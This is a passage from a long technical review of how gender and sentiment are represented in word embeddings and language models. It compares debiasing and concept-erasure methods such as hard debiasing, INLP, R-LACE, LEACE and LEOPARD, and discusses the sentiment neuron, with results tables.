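After hard debiasing, male names were still more associated with career words and female names with family words (p ≈ 0). Male names also remained associated with mathematics rather than the arts (p = 0.00016), while their association with science rather than the arts was barely significant (p = 0.047). In GN-GloVe, all three p-values were below 0.01.

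WEAT's score for a word, s(w, A, B), is a projection. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, so the score equals w · (ā − b̄), where ā and b̄ are the averages of the two attribute sets. If the attributes were equalised pairs, ā − b̄ would lie exactly along g and every neutralised word would score zero. Names such as Amy and Steve don't form such pairs, so their averages can differ in many directions besides g, and those differences also affect the score.

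In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) asked whether removing more directions would complete the debiasing. They computed the principal components of the differences between word pairs such as he–she in GloVe, Word2Vec and FastText embeddings, then removed the components one at a time. The first component accounted for about 48 percent of the variance in the differences, the first five for nearly 80 percent and the first ten for over 93 percent.

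Removing the first component brought the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction almost to zero in all three embeddings, and removing more components made no further difference. The WEAT score fell more slowly and irregularly, sometimes rising again as more components were removed. Removing any single component on its own had little effect on the score. Each additional removal also damaged the embeddings further by moving the vectors away from their original positions, and overall the words kept fewer of their original neighbours.

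The projection drops almost by definition, because the first component is more or less the gender direction. The WEAT result is more informative. Kresin and colleagues conclude that associations are spread over many dimensions, but any one WEAT score depends on a single direction, ā − b̄, and removing that direction from the target words would bring the score to zero. Their result shows that this direction doesn't match any of the leading components of the pair differences. Different names or target words would give another direction, and nobody could list all such directions in advance. The paper doesn't compare the damage with the effect of removing random directions, so it's unclear how much of it is specific to gender.

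The paper also assumes that the pair differences average to zero, which can't be true if they share a gender direction. Its formula doesn't subtract the average, so the first component can still capture what the pairs share. But the percentages are then shares of the differences' total squared length, not of their variance in the usual sense.

### A nonlinear alternative

Perhaps hard debiasing leaves so much behind because the gender information lies along a curve, which a flat subspace can't capture. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, tested this with a nonlinear version of the method. It uses a nonlinear function to map each word vector into a much larger space, finds the gender subspace there from the same kind of pairs, and removes it. A shortcut called a kernel gives the dot products in the larger space without computing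 the coordinates. With a linear kernel, the procedure is the same as the original method.

Nonlinear debiasing did no better than linear debiasing. In the Google News vectors, the WEAT effect size for careers and family was 1.62 before debiasing, 1.33 after linear debiasing and between 1.31 and 1.32 with three nonlinear kernels. A classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's could identify the original bias of 97.4 percent of words before debiasing, 70.2 percent after linear debiasing and between 71.5 and 72.0 percent after nonlinear debiasing. In the GloVe vectors, one nonlinear kernel did much worse than the linear method. The classifier was still 91.4 percent accurate, compared with 75.7 percent after linear debiasing.

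The linear figure of 70.2 percent is well below the 88.88 percent that Gonen and Goldberg measured on the same Google News vectors, but the setups differ. For example, Vargas and Cotterell neutralised every word, including the gendered ones, and skipped the equalising step.

Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias and that the original assumption of linearity was suitable, though they add that another nonlinear method might work better. Their results count against the idea that curvature is the main problem. They don't show that the linear subspace captures all of the bias, since a classifier that is right 70 percent of the time is still detecting some remaining gender information. And because both methods learn from the defining pairs, neither can find an association, linear or not, that is absent from those pairs.

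### Several things called gender

Part of the difficulty is that "gender" names several properties. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, separates lexical gender, which is part of the meaning of words like "father" and "waitress", from social gender, which covers roles, norms and identity and isn't limited to two values. Grammatical gender is a third property, which sorts nouns into classes that other words in the sentence must agree with. A language can have from two to several tens of these classes. The German word for "stork", for example, is masculine even when the bird is female.

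The ten word pairs that define g differ in lexical gender, but researchers use g to measure social stereotypes. They can partly overlook this difference in English because its nouns have no grammatical gender. In Spanish, "enfermera" (a female nurse) is closer to the female words and "enfermero" (a male nurse) to the male ones, as they should be, so a projection onto a gender direction is no longer a sign of bias.

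Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated two gender directions, one semantic and one grammatical. They found the semantic direction from pairs like "mujer" and "hombre" (woman and man), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had. Most nouns for objects have no counterpart of the other grammatical gender, so they chose the grammatical direction that best separates about 3,000 masculine nouns from about 3,000 feminine ones. This direction predicted the grammatical gender of new nouns with 92 percent accuracy in Spanish and 83 percent in French.

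The grammatical and semantic gender directions had a cosine of 0.389, which puts them about 67 degrees apart. They overlap because a word like "mujer" (woman) is feminine in both grammar and meaning. Zhou and colleagues subtracted the overlap from the semantic direction, which removes about 15 percent of its squared length. Most Spanish nouns for objects, such as the words for "map" and "spoon", lay near zero along the corrected direction. The two forms of each occupation lay on opposite sides, but the feminine forms were further from zero. The bias here is an asymmetry. For example, "abogado" (a male lawyer) is closer to the English word "lawyer" than "abogada" (a female lawyer) is. Removing the gender component from both words would destroy their meaning, so the method moves them until they are equally far from a neutral point.

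Zhou and colleagues point out that Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test doesn't carry over to languages with grammatical gender. The Spanish words for "table" and "female nurse" might end up in one cluster only because both take feminine articles and adjectives. The grammatical signal can also be larger than the topical gender bias. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports this and adds that reducing words to their dictionary forms may weaken both effects.

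Contextual language models need the same separation. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, placed almost 6,000 Spanish and almost 6,000 French nouns for objects into short, bland sentences and compared ways of finding the grammatical gender direction in four models. The difference between the masculine and feminine averages worked better than directions from trained classifiers. Template sentences also gave a cleaner direction than Wikipedia text, where a noun's grammatical gender is mixed with its subject matter.

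### When the vector depends on the sentence

A word embedding has only one vector for "nurse", so it can't represent whether a particular nurse is a man. A contextual model can, because its vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied one such model, the 2018 language model ELMo, in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*. They swapped the genders in 400 sentences containing gendered words and computed how the vectors of the occupation words changed.

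Two principal components stood out in these differences, compared with one in the word embeddings. In a plot of a few selected sentences, one component separated occupation words in "he" sentences from the same words in "she" sentences. The other separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse", whatever the pronoun. This suggests, but does not establish, that ELMo represented the person's gender separately from the job's gender stereotype.

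A nonlinear classifier used the occupation word's ELMo vector to predict whether the person was a man or a woman, and was correct for 95.1 percent of the men and 80.6 percent of the women. The gap may be because ELMo was trained on text with about three times as many male pronouns as female ones. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found that ELMo's vectors have a smaller component along the gender direction than ordinary word embeddings do. Together with the classifier's accuracy, this is further evidence that the size of the projection is a poor measure of how much gender information a vector contains.

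The bias affected a program that used ELMo to work out which person a pronoun refers to. On sentences where only the meaning gives the answer, its score was 29.6 points higher when the answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. When Zhao and colleagues averaged each vector with the one from the gender-swapped sentence, which should cancel the pronoun's contribution, the gap was still 14.3 points. Retraining the program on a mixture of original and gender-swapped text reduced the gap to 1.0.

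### Gender in current language models

In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2016 procedure on Llama-3.1, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3.5, language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine of the ten original pairs, leaving out Mary–John because they wanted to test the direction on names. For each word, they averaged the model's vectors over 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, half of them made by swapping a word for its partner. The first principal component explained 32 to 42 percent of the variance, much more than any other component except in Mistral, where the second was also substantial.

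They then tried to predict whether each of 470 first names belongs mostly to women or mostly to men. One classifier received the name's whole vector, and another received only its projection onto the first component.

| Model | Whole vector | Projection only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
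| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

A single number, the projection onto the gender direction, therefore does about as well as the thousands in the whole vector. This is good evidence that the direction is readable, but it doesn't show that the direction captures everything the vector encodes about gender. The projection is computed from the whole vector, so it can't contain more information, yet it gave better predictions in OLMo and Phi. The classifiers trained on the whole vector must have missed some of the information in it. This isn't surprising, since they had only about 330 names to learn from and could find accidental patterns in thousands of coordinates.

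A name's projection also changed with context, becoming more feminine in a sentence about a nurse and more masculine in one about a comedian. The researchers then changed the names in short biographies and asked the models for each person's occupation, using over 12 million prompts. Feminine names often raised the probability of jobs that mostly women hold. However, a name's projection was only weakly related to these changes, and An and colleagues say that using it to detect biased behaviour reliably remains difficult.

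Changing the activations tests more directly what a model uses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) edited the activations of Llama-2-7B to switch the gender, then tested whether the model preferred words of the new gender and whether newly trained probes could still detect the original one. A simple method that matches the averages of the two groups made the model prefer the new gender in 81.4 percent of cases, but it also made the original gender easier to detect, raising probe accuracy from 78.1 percent on the unedited activations to 93.8 percent. The paper's nonlinear method switched the preference in 99.2 percent of cases and lowered probe accuracy to 63.3 percent, though accuracy in reading the person's profession fell by 6.7 points. Unlike the nonlinear debiasing of word embeddings, this method clearly beat the simpler ones, but it still left some of the original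 gender detectable.

Removing gender stereotypes without damaging the model's knowledge of gendered word meanings may be harder still. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared prompts where gender is part of a word's meaning ("The woman is nice, isn't…") with prompts where it comes only from a stereotype ("The nurse is nice, isn't…"). For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections inside Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B that reproduced at least 80 percent of the model's behaviour. In Llama, the connections that predict gender from stereotyped words also fully reproduced the model's performance at predicting gender from pronouns.

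When Veloso and Schütze disabled the neurons that mattered most for stereotypes, the models also became much worse at factual gender. This looked like an improvement on some bias tests, because a model that no longer connects "woman" with "she" also has a weaker preference between "she" and "he" after "nurse". The experiment counts against removing bias neuron by neuron, but a direction that combines many neurons might still separate stereotypes from factual gender, since two concepts can share all their neurons and have different directions.

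## Does the number of directions removed measure a concept's dimension?

If a classifier can still detect gender after one direction is removed, we can keep removing directions until no classifier can. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for doing this, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It took so many rounds that the paper described gender as occupying "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) removed only one direction from the same kind of embedding, and linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. These conflicting counts can't both be the dimension of gender, and neither one is.

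### Two ways to erase gender

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict a label such as gender, then subtracts each activation vector's component along the classifier's direction. That classifier can no longer predict the label, but a new one trained on the remaining components may. INLP therefore repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

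The 2020 experiment used GloVe embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased by their projections onto he − she, and added 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier at first separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3 percent after 35. Removing the differences between the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues instead left it at 80.7 percent. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender is encoded in many subtle ways that people wouldn't think of.

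However, it is odd to call this label many-dimensional, because it depends only on a word's projection onto he − she, which is a single number. A classifier can use other directions only because they correlate with that number.

The 2022 method, R-LACE, fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for the best ones to remove. It treats the search as a game in which one player chooses the weights of a linear classifier to minimize its error, and the other chooses which directions to remove to maximize that error. The game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the search can't blend one choice gradually into another. R-LACE therefore lets the second player shrink a direction partway instead of only keeping or deleting it. The program improves each player's choice in small, alternating steps, and the result is close to an ordinary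 projection.

On the GloVe words, removing one direction with R-LACE brought the accuracy of linear classifiers down to about 50 percent, while INLP hadn't reached chance after removing 20. The researchers also tried both methods on short biographies, represented by vectors from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that predict each person's gender and profession.

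| Directions removed from BERT's vectors | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, chosen by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100, chosen by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1, chosen by R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Removing INLP's first direction had almost no effect, although the classifier that supplied it predicted gender nearly perfectly. Evidently, a direction can be good for predicting a concept even if removing it does little to erase that concept.

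### Why two classes need only one direction

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explained why one direction was enough. A set of vectors is linearly guarded if no linear classifier can use it to predict the label better than a constant guess. The paper proved that this is true exactly when every class has the same average vector.

The proof requires the loss, the number that a classifier minimises in training, to be convex. This means that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Replacing every vector with the average of its class therefore can't raise a linear classifier's average loss. If the class averages are all equal, this replacement makes every vector the same, and the classifier makes the same prediction for all of them, so some constant guess does at least as well as any linear classifier. Conversely, if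 two class averages differ, a classifier that guesses a constant can lower its loss by changing its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

To guard a label with two classes, you therefore only have to remove one direction, the difference between the two class averages. With k classes, the differences between the first average and the others span at most k − 1 directions, and removing them makes all the averages equal.

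"Better than a constant guess" means a lower loss here, not a higher percentage of correct answers. Suppose every vector in class A has the value 0, while a third of those in class B have the value 2 and the rest have −1. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the value no weight. But the rule "B if the value is below −0.5" is right for all of A and two-thirds of B. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that some scores that rank examples can be informative even when the averages are equal. The gap between loss and accuracy is usually small in practice, but it can matter when a class contains outliers.

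Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already tried removing the difference between the averages. For two genders this took one projection, compared with 10 to 15 for INLP. With neutral words as a third class, two projections reduced accuracy to 34.1 percent, about what guessing gives.

They also suggested why INLP's classifiers give poor directions. The usual classifier, a support vector machine, separates the classes by the widest possible gap. The position of that gap depends on the few points nearest to it, so the resulting direction may not reflect where most of the points lie, whereas the class averages depend on every point.

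INLP did score better on some tests after its many projections. For example, its vectors matched human judgments of word similarity more closely and showed weaker associations on some versions of WEAT. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by removing the mean difference and then some randomly chosen directions. This is strong evidence that many of INLP's later directions had little to do with gender.

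The excess grows with more classes. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT using 18 tags, such as noun and verb. Their method removed 17 dimensions, consistent with the k − 1 rule. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

The extra removals also changed where part of speech seemed to matter most. When the researchers erased it at one layer at a time, INLP hurt the model's word predictions most at layer 6, while the more precise method hurt them most at layer 11. INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions, so nobody could tell how much of its effect came from losing part of speech.

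For a two-valued label, the k − 1 rule says that removing at most one direction is enough, whatever the concept's dimension, so finding that one is enough is no evidence that the concept is one-dimensional. In the compass example, north was (0, 1), east (1, 0), south (0, −1) and west (−1, 0). If the label is "north or east" against "south or west", the averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). Removing the diagonal between them guards the label completely, even though headings occupy a plane. If we use all four headings as labels, the rule allows up to three directions, but removing two is enough because the averages lie in a plane.

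### A one-dimensional concept that takes two removals

INLP's larger counts don't measure a concept's dimension either. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) show this in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, using a concept constructed to be one-dimensional.

Let S and N be independent random numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of S, and N is irrelevant. The activation vector is

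X = (S + aN, N)

where the number a sets how much of N leaks into the first coordinate. Take a = 1, so that X = (S + N, N). The best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers S exactly. Its weights are (1, −1).

INLP removes this direction. The remaining component lies along the perpendicular direction (1, 1) and is proportional to (S + N) + N = S + 2N. It still has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S, so a new classifier can use it to predict the label correctly about 65 percent of the time. INLP therefore has to remove a second direction, which leaves nothing.

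We can now remove the direction along which the class averages differ. N averages zero in both classes, so the averages differ only in the first coordinate and the direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves only N, which contains no information about the label, so one removal is enough to prevent even a nonlinear classifier from recovering the label.

INLP fails here because it removes the direction used to read S, but S is stored along a different direction, as "cat" was in the earlier example with "happy". The two differ because the reading weights (1, −1) have to cancel N as well as read S. Removing the reading direction damages N and leaves some of S behind.

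The method of Belrose and colleagues, which is also called LEACE, uses both vectors. It was designed to guard the label while changing the activations as little as possible. If r is the vector of classifier weights, δ is the difference between the class averages and μ is the overall average, then for two classes LEACE gives

x′ = x − [r·(x − μ) / (r·δ)] δ

LEACE measures the concept with r and subtracts it along δ. In the example, r·x is S, so LEACE turns (S + N, N) into (N, N), and the average squared change is 1. Removing the mean difference in the ordinary way gives (0, N), and the average squared change is 2 because this also deletes the N in the first coordinate. INLP deletes both coordinates, which raises the average squared change to 3.

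Two methods that remove the same number of directions can harm a model's predictions by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. With LEACE, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Another method, which removes as many directions but ignores the correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than guessing words from their frequencies alone. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

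Jin and colleagues' theorem generalises the example. The repeated procedure stops after one removal when a = 0 and after two for every other value of a. Yet in every case one direction is enough to predict the label, and removing one direction is enough to erase it. Changing a only remixes the coordinates in a way that anyone who knows a can undo, so the vector carries the same information for every value of a.

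The count can be much further off. In another simulation, the target depended on two dimensions of an eight-dimensional space. When the researchers only rotated the space, the procedure removed two directions. When they stretched it up to three times as much in some directions as in others, the procedure removed all eight in each of 50 trials.

The theorem applies only to linear methods. It assumes unlimited data, a classifier trained by least squares (with or without a penalty on large weights), and a procedure that stops only when nothing is left to find. If a is small, the leftover signal is faint, and a researcher who stops when accuracy falls below some threshold would reasonably stop after one removal.

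To test whether the problem occurs in practice, the group copied the procedure of a 2026 study by Sonia Joseph and colleagues, which estimated how many dimensions physical variables occupy in video models by counting directions. They generated 4,000 examples in which an angle occupied two dimensions and noise occupied two more. Each round removed two directions. All 20 runs correctly stopped after one round when the angle and the noise were kept apart, and also when a = 0.25. With a = 1, the runs continued for an average of 5.75 rounds, even though the researchers stopped any run that reached eight. This gives a count of more than eleven directions in a four-dimensional space, because the later rounds partly removed the same directions again.

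Real activations showed the same sensitivity. Jin and colleagues used probes on features from V-JEPA2, a video model, to detect whether a hand was touching an object. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random example with contact above a random example without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. After they removed ten directions, this probability was 0.665, but it was 0.776 when they first remixed the features without losing any information.

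Jin and colleagues accept that a network's lengths and angles are worth studying as they are, since the network learned one particular set of coordinates. They object to reporting the number of directions removed as a property of the concept, because that number also depends on how the researcher measures length, trains the probe and decides when to stop. The number stays the same if you transform the measure of length and the probe's penalty along with the coordinates, but the mathematics doesn't determine which measure of length to start with.

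Limited data can inflate the count too. In another test with 1,024 dimensions, the label was the sign of the first coordinate, so deleting that coordinate would erase it. When the researchers estimated the mean difference from 100 examples and removed it, a new probe still scored 0.881 on the same measure, compared with 0.572 when they used 8,000 examples. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the concept was spread over many directions, when it had one direction that was poorly estimated.

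### What nonlinear classifiers still find

Linear classifiers can't separate two classes that have the same average, but the classes can still be arranged differently. Suppose a network represents people with two coordinates. The first is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. The second is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average (0, 0). Linear guardedness already holds, so LEACE would remove nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a nonlinear classifier can learn to compute it.

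A linear classifier trained only on the nurses could also predict gender perfectly from the second coordinate. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that guarding a whole dataset doesn't guard its subsets, and used nurses as an example. They suggested training each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession to remove this kind of information too.

Nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from the GloVe embeddings after each method had been applied. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network identified the gender label of 85.0 percent of words. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6 percent after mean projection. After R-LACE had removed one direction, two kinds of nonlinear classifier were right more than 90 percent of the time. The results of Ravfogel and colleagues support the claim that R-LACE removes the gender information a linear classifier can use,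 and they advise feeding the edited vectors only to linear classifiers. Their 2022 statement that removing this one-dimensional subspace "exhaustively removes the gender concept" is stronger than those results support.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tried to remove the remaining nonlinear information with a method called LEOPARD. It also deletes a subspace, but chooses the subspace so that deleting it gives each class the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. It measures the difference between two distributions by comparing distances between vectors within a class with distances between vectors from different classes. With the distance function they use, this measure is zero only if the distributions are identical. The user decides how many dimensions to keep. The most effective version first removes the linear information with a form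 of LEACE, then searches for what remains.

They tested it on GloVe words with two labels (male-biased and female-biased) and with three (adding neutral). Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers labeled every word correctly in both tasks.

| GloVe vectors | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| LEOPARD alone, 75 dimensions kept | 57.3% | 39.7% |
| LEACE then LEOPARD, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 36.3% |
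| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% |

The second version almost completely hid the label from nonlinear classifiers, but it deleted 175 of the 300 dimensions. Linear erasure needs to delete only one dimension for two labels and at most two for three. The correlation with human judgments of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64, a modest loss given how many dimensions were deleted. The loss was larger for BERT's biography vectors. Keeping 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy from 99.4 to 54.1 percent, close to the 53.5 percent for guessing, but it also lowered profession accuracy from 80.0 to 54.1 percent.

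Deleting 175 dimensions to hide gender does not show that gender has 175 dimensions. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single number is best, because removing more dimensions erases more gender information but leaves the word vectors less useful. Two competing methods hid gender about as well by bending the space instead of deleting dimensions, so they give no count at all. The labels also come from grouping words by their projection onto the gender direction, as they did in the INLP experiment. The many deleted dimensions presumably held information about topics such as sport and family, which a flexible classifier can use to infer a word's original position along that direction.

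Even near-chance results like these apply only to the classifiers tried so far. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without ruining the vectors, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold a concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking a code.

### A feature that disappears with one direction

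English speakers say "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound, so to choose between them a language model needs information about how the next word is pronounced, although it learns only from text. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for this information in the word vectors of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

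A word's first letter usually indicates its first sound, so Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier only on ordinary words such as "banana" and "apple", then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. This is good evidence that the direction encodes sound and not spelling. The models also use this direction, since they switched between "a" and "an" when Kim and Lee built vectors for made-up words and varied only the component along it.

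They then took INLP's first step, removing the classifier's direction and training again. The new linear classifier failed, and so did a small neural network. The table gives the neural network's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ordinary words, before removal | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
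| Linear, ordinary words, after removal | 40.8% | 38.3% | 51.7% |
| Linear, labels shuffled at random | 61.2% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| Nonlinear, exceptions, before removal | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Nonlinear, exceptions, after removal | 54.2% | 54.2% | 48.6% |

After removal, the linear scores are clearly worse than the scores with shuffled labels. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, gives a likely explanation. Removing the mean difference from a dataset makes the two class averages equal, say both 0. If a held-out test example lies at 1 and its class has ten members, the other nine must average −1/9. The held-out example is then closer to the other class's average, so a classifier that picks the nearest average gets it wrong. The same happens to every example that isn't exactly at the average. Johansson found that INLP with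 logistic regression, the kind of classifier Kim and Lee used, also pushes accuracy far below chance.

Scores below chance are therefore a side effect of testing on the same examples that determined the removed direction, and don't show that the information is gone. In some of Johansson's tests, a program could even recover the original labels by grouping the examples that were least alike.

The exceptions are a cleaner test because Kim and Lee didn't use them to find the direction. But the test has only 41 to 50 words, fewer than a third of which begin with a vowel sound, so a score of 54 percent could still reflect a weak signal that a larger test would detect. The nonlinear result is still the important one, because the k − 1 rule guarantees only that removing *some* single direction will make linear classifiers fail for any two-valued label, not that nonlinear classifiers will fail too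 or that the first classifier's weights will be the right direction to remove.

Both happened here, probably because the sound at the start of a word has little to do with its meaning. In Jin and colleagues' example, this corresponds to *a* being close to zero. Hardly anything else in the vector correlates with the feature, so the classifier has little to cancel, and the direction used to read the feature is nearly the same as the direction that stores it. The gender labels in GloVe, by contrast, correlate with many topics that a classifier can still use after the original direction is removed.

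## How much did the sentiment neuron hold?

When Kim and Lee removed one direction and retrained their classifiers, the new classifiers failed. By contrast, a classifier retrained without the sentiment neuron labels film reviews about as accurately as before, although the neuron alone is enough to label more than 90 percent of them correctly.

### A network that predicts the next character

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI wanted to learn a good representation of sentences without labels. A well-known earlier method was trained on books but tested on tasks such as judging product reviews, and they suspected that this mismatch explained its weak results. They therefore trained on text close to the task they cared about, using 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, or about 38 billion bytes.

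The network reads a review one byte at a time, usually one character in English, and predicts the next byte. It has a single layer of 4,096 units, all of which it updates after every byte. Training took a month on four graphics processors. By the end, its prediction error averaged 1.12 bits per byte, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely characters.

The network is a kind of LSTM (long short-term memory). Each unit in an LSTM has a running value, its cell state, which carries information forward through the text. For each new byte, the network computes a fraction f of the old value to keep, a candidate value g between −1 and 1, and a fraction i of the candidate to add. The new cell state is

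c′ = f·c + i·g

Suppose a unit's cell state is 0.8 after some praise, and the next character completes the word "broken". If f = 0.99, i = 0.5 and g = −0.6, the new value is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.492. The fraction f determines how long old information lasts. After 200 characters, 13 percent of a value remains if f is 0.99 at every step, and 82 percent remains if f is 0.999.

In an ordinary LSTM, the weights that connect one step to the next are the same for every character. Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM, in which these weights change with the current character, because it learned faster in their trials.

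The opinion expressed so far in a review helps predict the rest of it. After a string of complaints, "a waste of money" is more likely and "highly recommended" is less likely. Radford and colleagues suggest this as one reason the network tracks sentiment.

### How a sparse classifier exposed one unit

To classify a text, the researchers ran the language model over it, recorded the 4,096 cell states after the last byte and squashed each one into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a linear probe on these numbers using labelled examples, keeping the language model fixed.

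The probe had an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ|wᵢ|, the total size of the weights, to the loss. This tends to set most weights to exactly zero. Suppose one unit is 1 for good reviews and −1 for bad ones, while ten weaker units are 0.5 and −0.5. A probe could give good reviews a score of 2 by putting a weight of 2 on the strong unit, for a penalty of 2, or a weight of 0.4 on each weak unit, for a penalty of 4. With the more common L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, the penalty would be 4 for using the strong unit and only 1.6 for using the ten weak ones.

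According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the L1 probe "used surprisingly few of the learned units". When the researchers looked at the weights, one unit stood out. This is evidence that sentiment lines up with a unit, because no single weight would have dominated if the network had spread sentiment evenly over hundreds of units. But a sparse probe can leave out other units that carry sentiment. In the example above, the ten weak units get a weight of zero although they separate good reviews from bad ones perfectly.

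Radford and colleagues then discarded the other 4,095 units and fitted a threshold to this one. With that threshold, they correctly labelled 92.30 percent of test reviews from the film site IMDB, which beat a strong method trained directly on labelled reviews (91.87 percent). All 4,096 units together scored 92.88 percent, and the best published system scored 94.09 percent. A histogram of the unit's values at the end of each review had two humps, one mostly of negative reviews and the other mostly of positive ones.

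The unit's value also changes sensibly during a review. OpenAI's post shows it changing sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but it responds to more than individual opinion words. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", it falls after "lost" and again at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, a probe on all the units was right 91.8 percent of the time. The previous record, 90.2 percent, came from a combination of 30 models. The probe needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier neural network trained on all 6,920. A strong sentiment unit would explain this, since the probe would have little to learn beyond which unit to use and where to put the threshold.

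### Where the representation was weak

SST also has finer labels, in five steps from very negative to very positive. On these, the probe was right 52.9 percent of the time, slightly below the record of 53.6 percent. Radford and colleagues call this confusing, because they had clearly beaten the record with two labels. Perhaps the network represents whether an opinion is favourable more precisely than how strong it is. But the probe used all 4,096 units, so its score is weak evidence about the sentiment neuron in particular. The IMDB histogram doesn't show whether the neuron tracks strength either, because those reviews have only two labels and we can't tell whether a value between the humps means a lukewarm review.

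On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many added only a little over one percentage point. The final accuracy was 95.22 percent, slightly below the 95.64 percent of a linear classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues give several likely reasons. Yelp reviews discuss hospitality and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. The network also seems to rely mostly on the last few sentences of a long text. Finally, a linear probe on fixed features can improve only so far, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

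The network also did worse on sentiment outside reviews. It beat earlier methods on two sets of short film and product reviews, but on MPQA, a test of whether phrases express positive or negative opinions, it scored 88.5 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the best supervised method. This suggests that the network learned sentiment specifically as people express it in reviews.

### What remains without the unit

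Radford and colleagues noted that using all the units scored only 0.58 points higher on IMDB than using the sentiment unit alone. They took this to suggest that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the network retains. But the other units would add little even if they held a full second copy of that information, as in the earlier example of a network that stores sentiment twice.

To measure how much sentiment information the other units hold, you have to remove the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, using the weights OpenAI had released. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on all but the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone. They used SST, IMDB, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (MR), and customer product reviews (CR).

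| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

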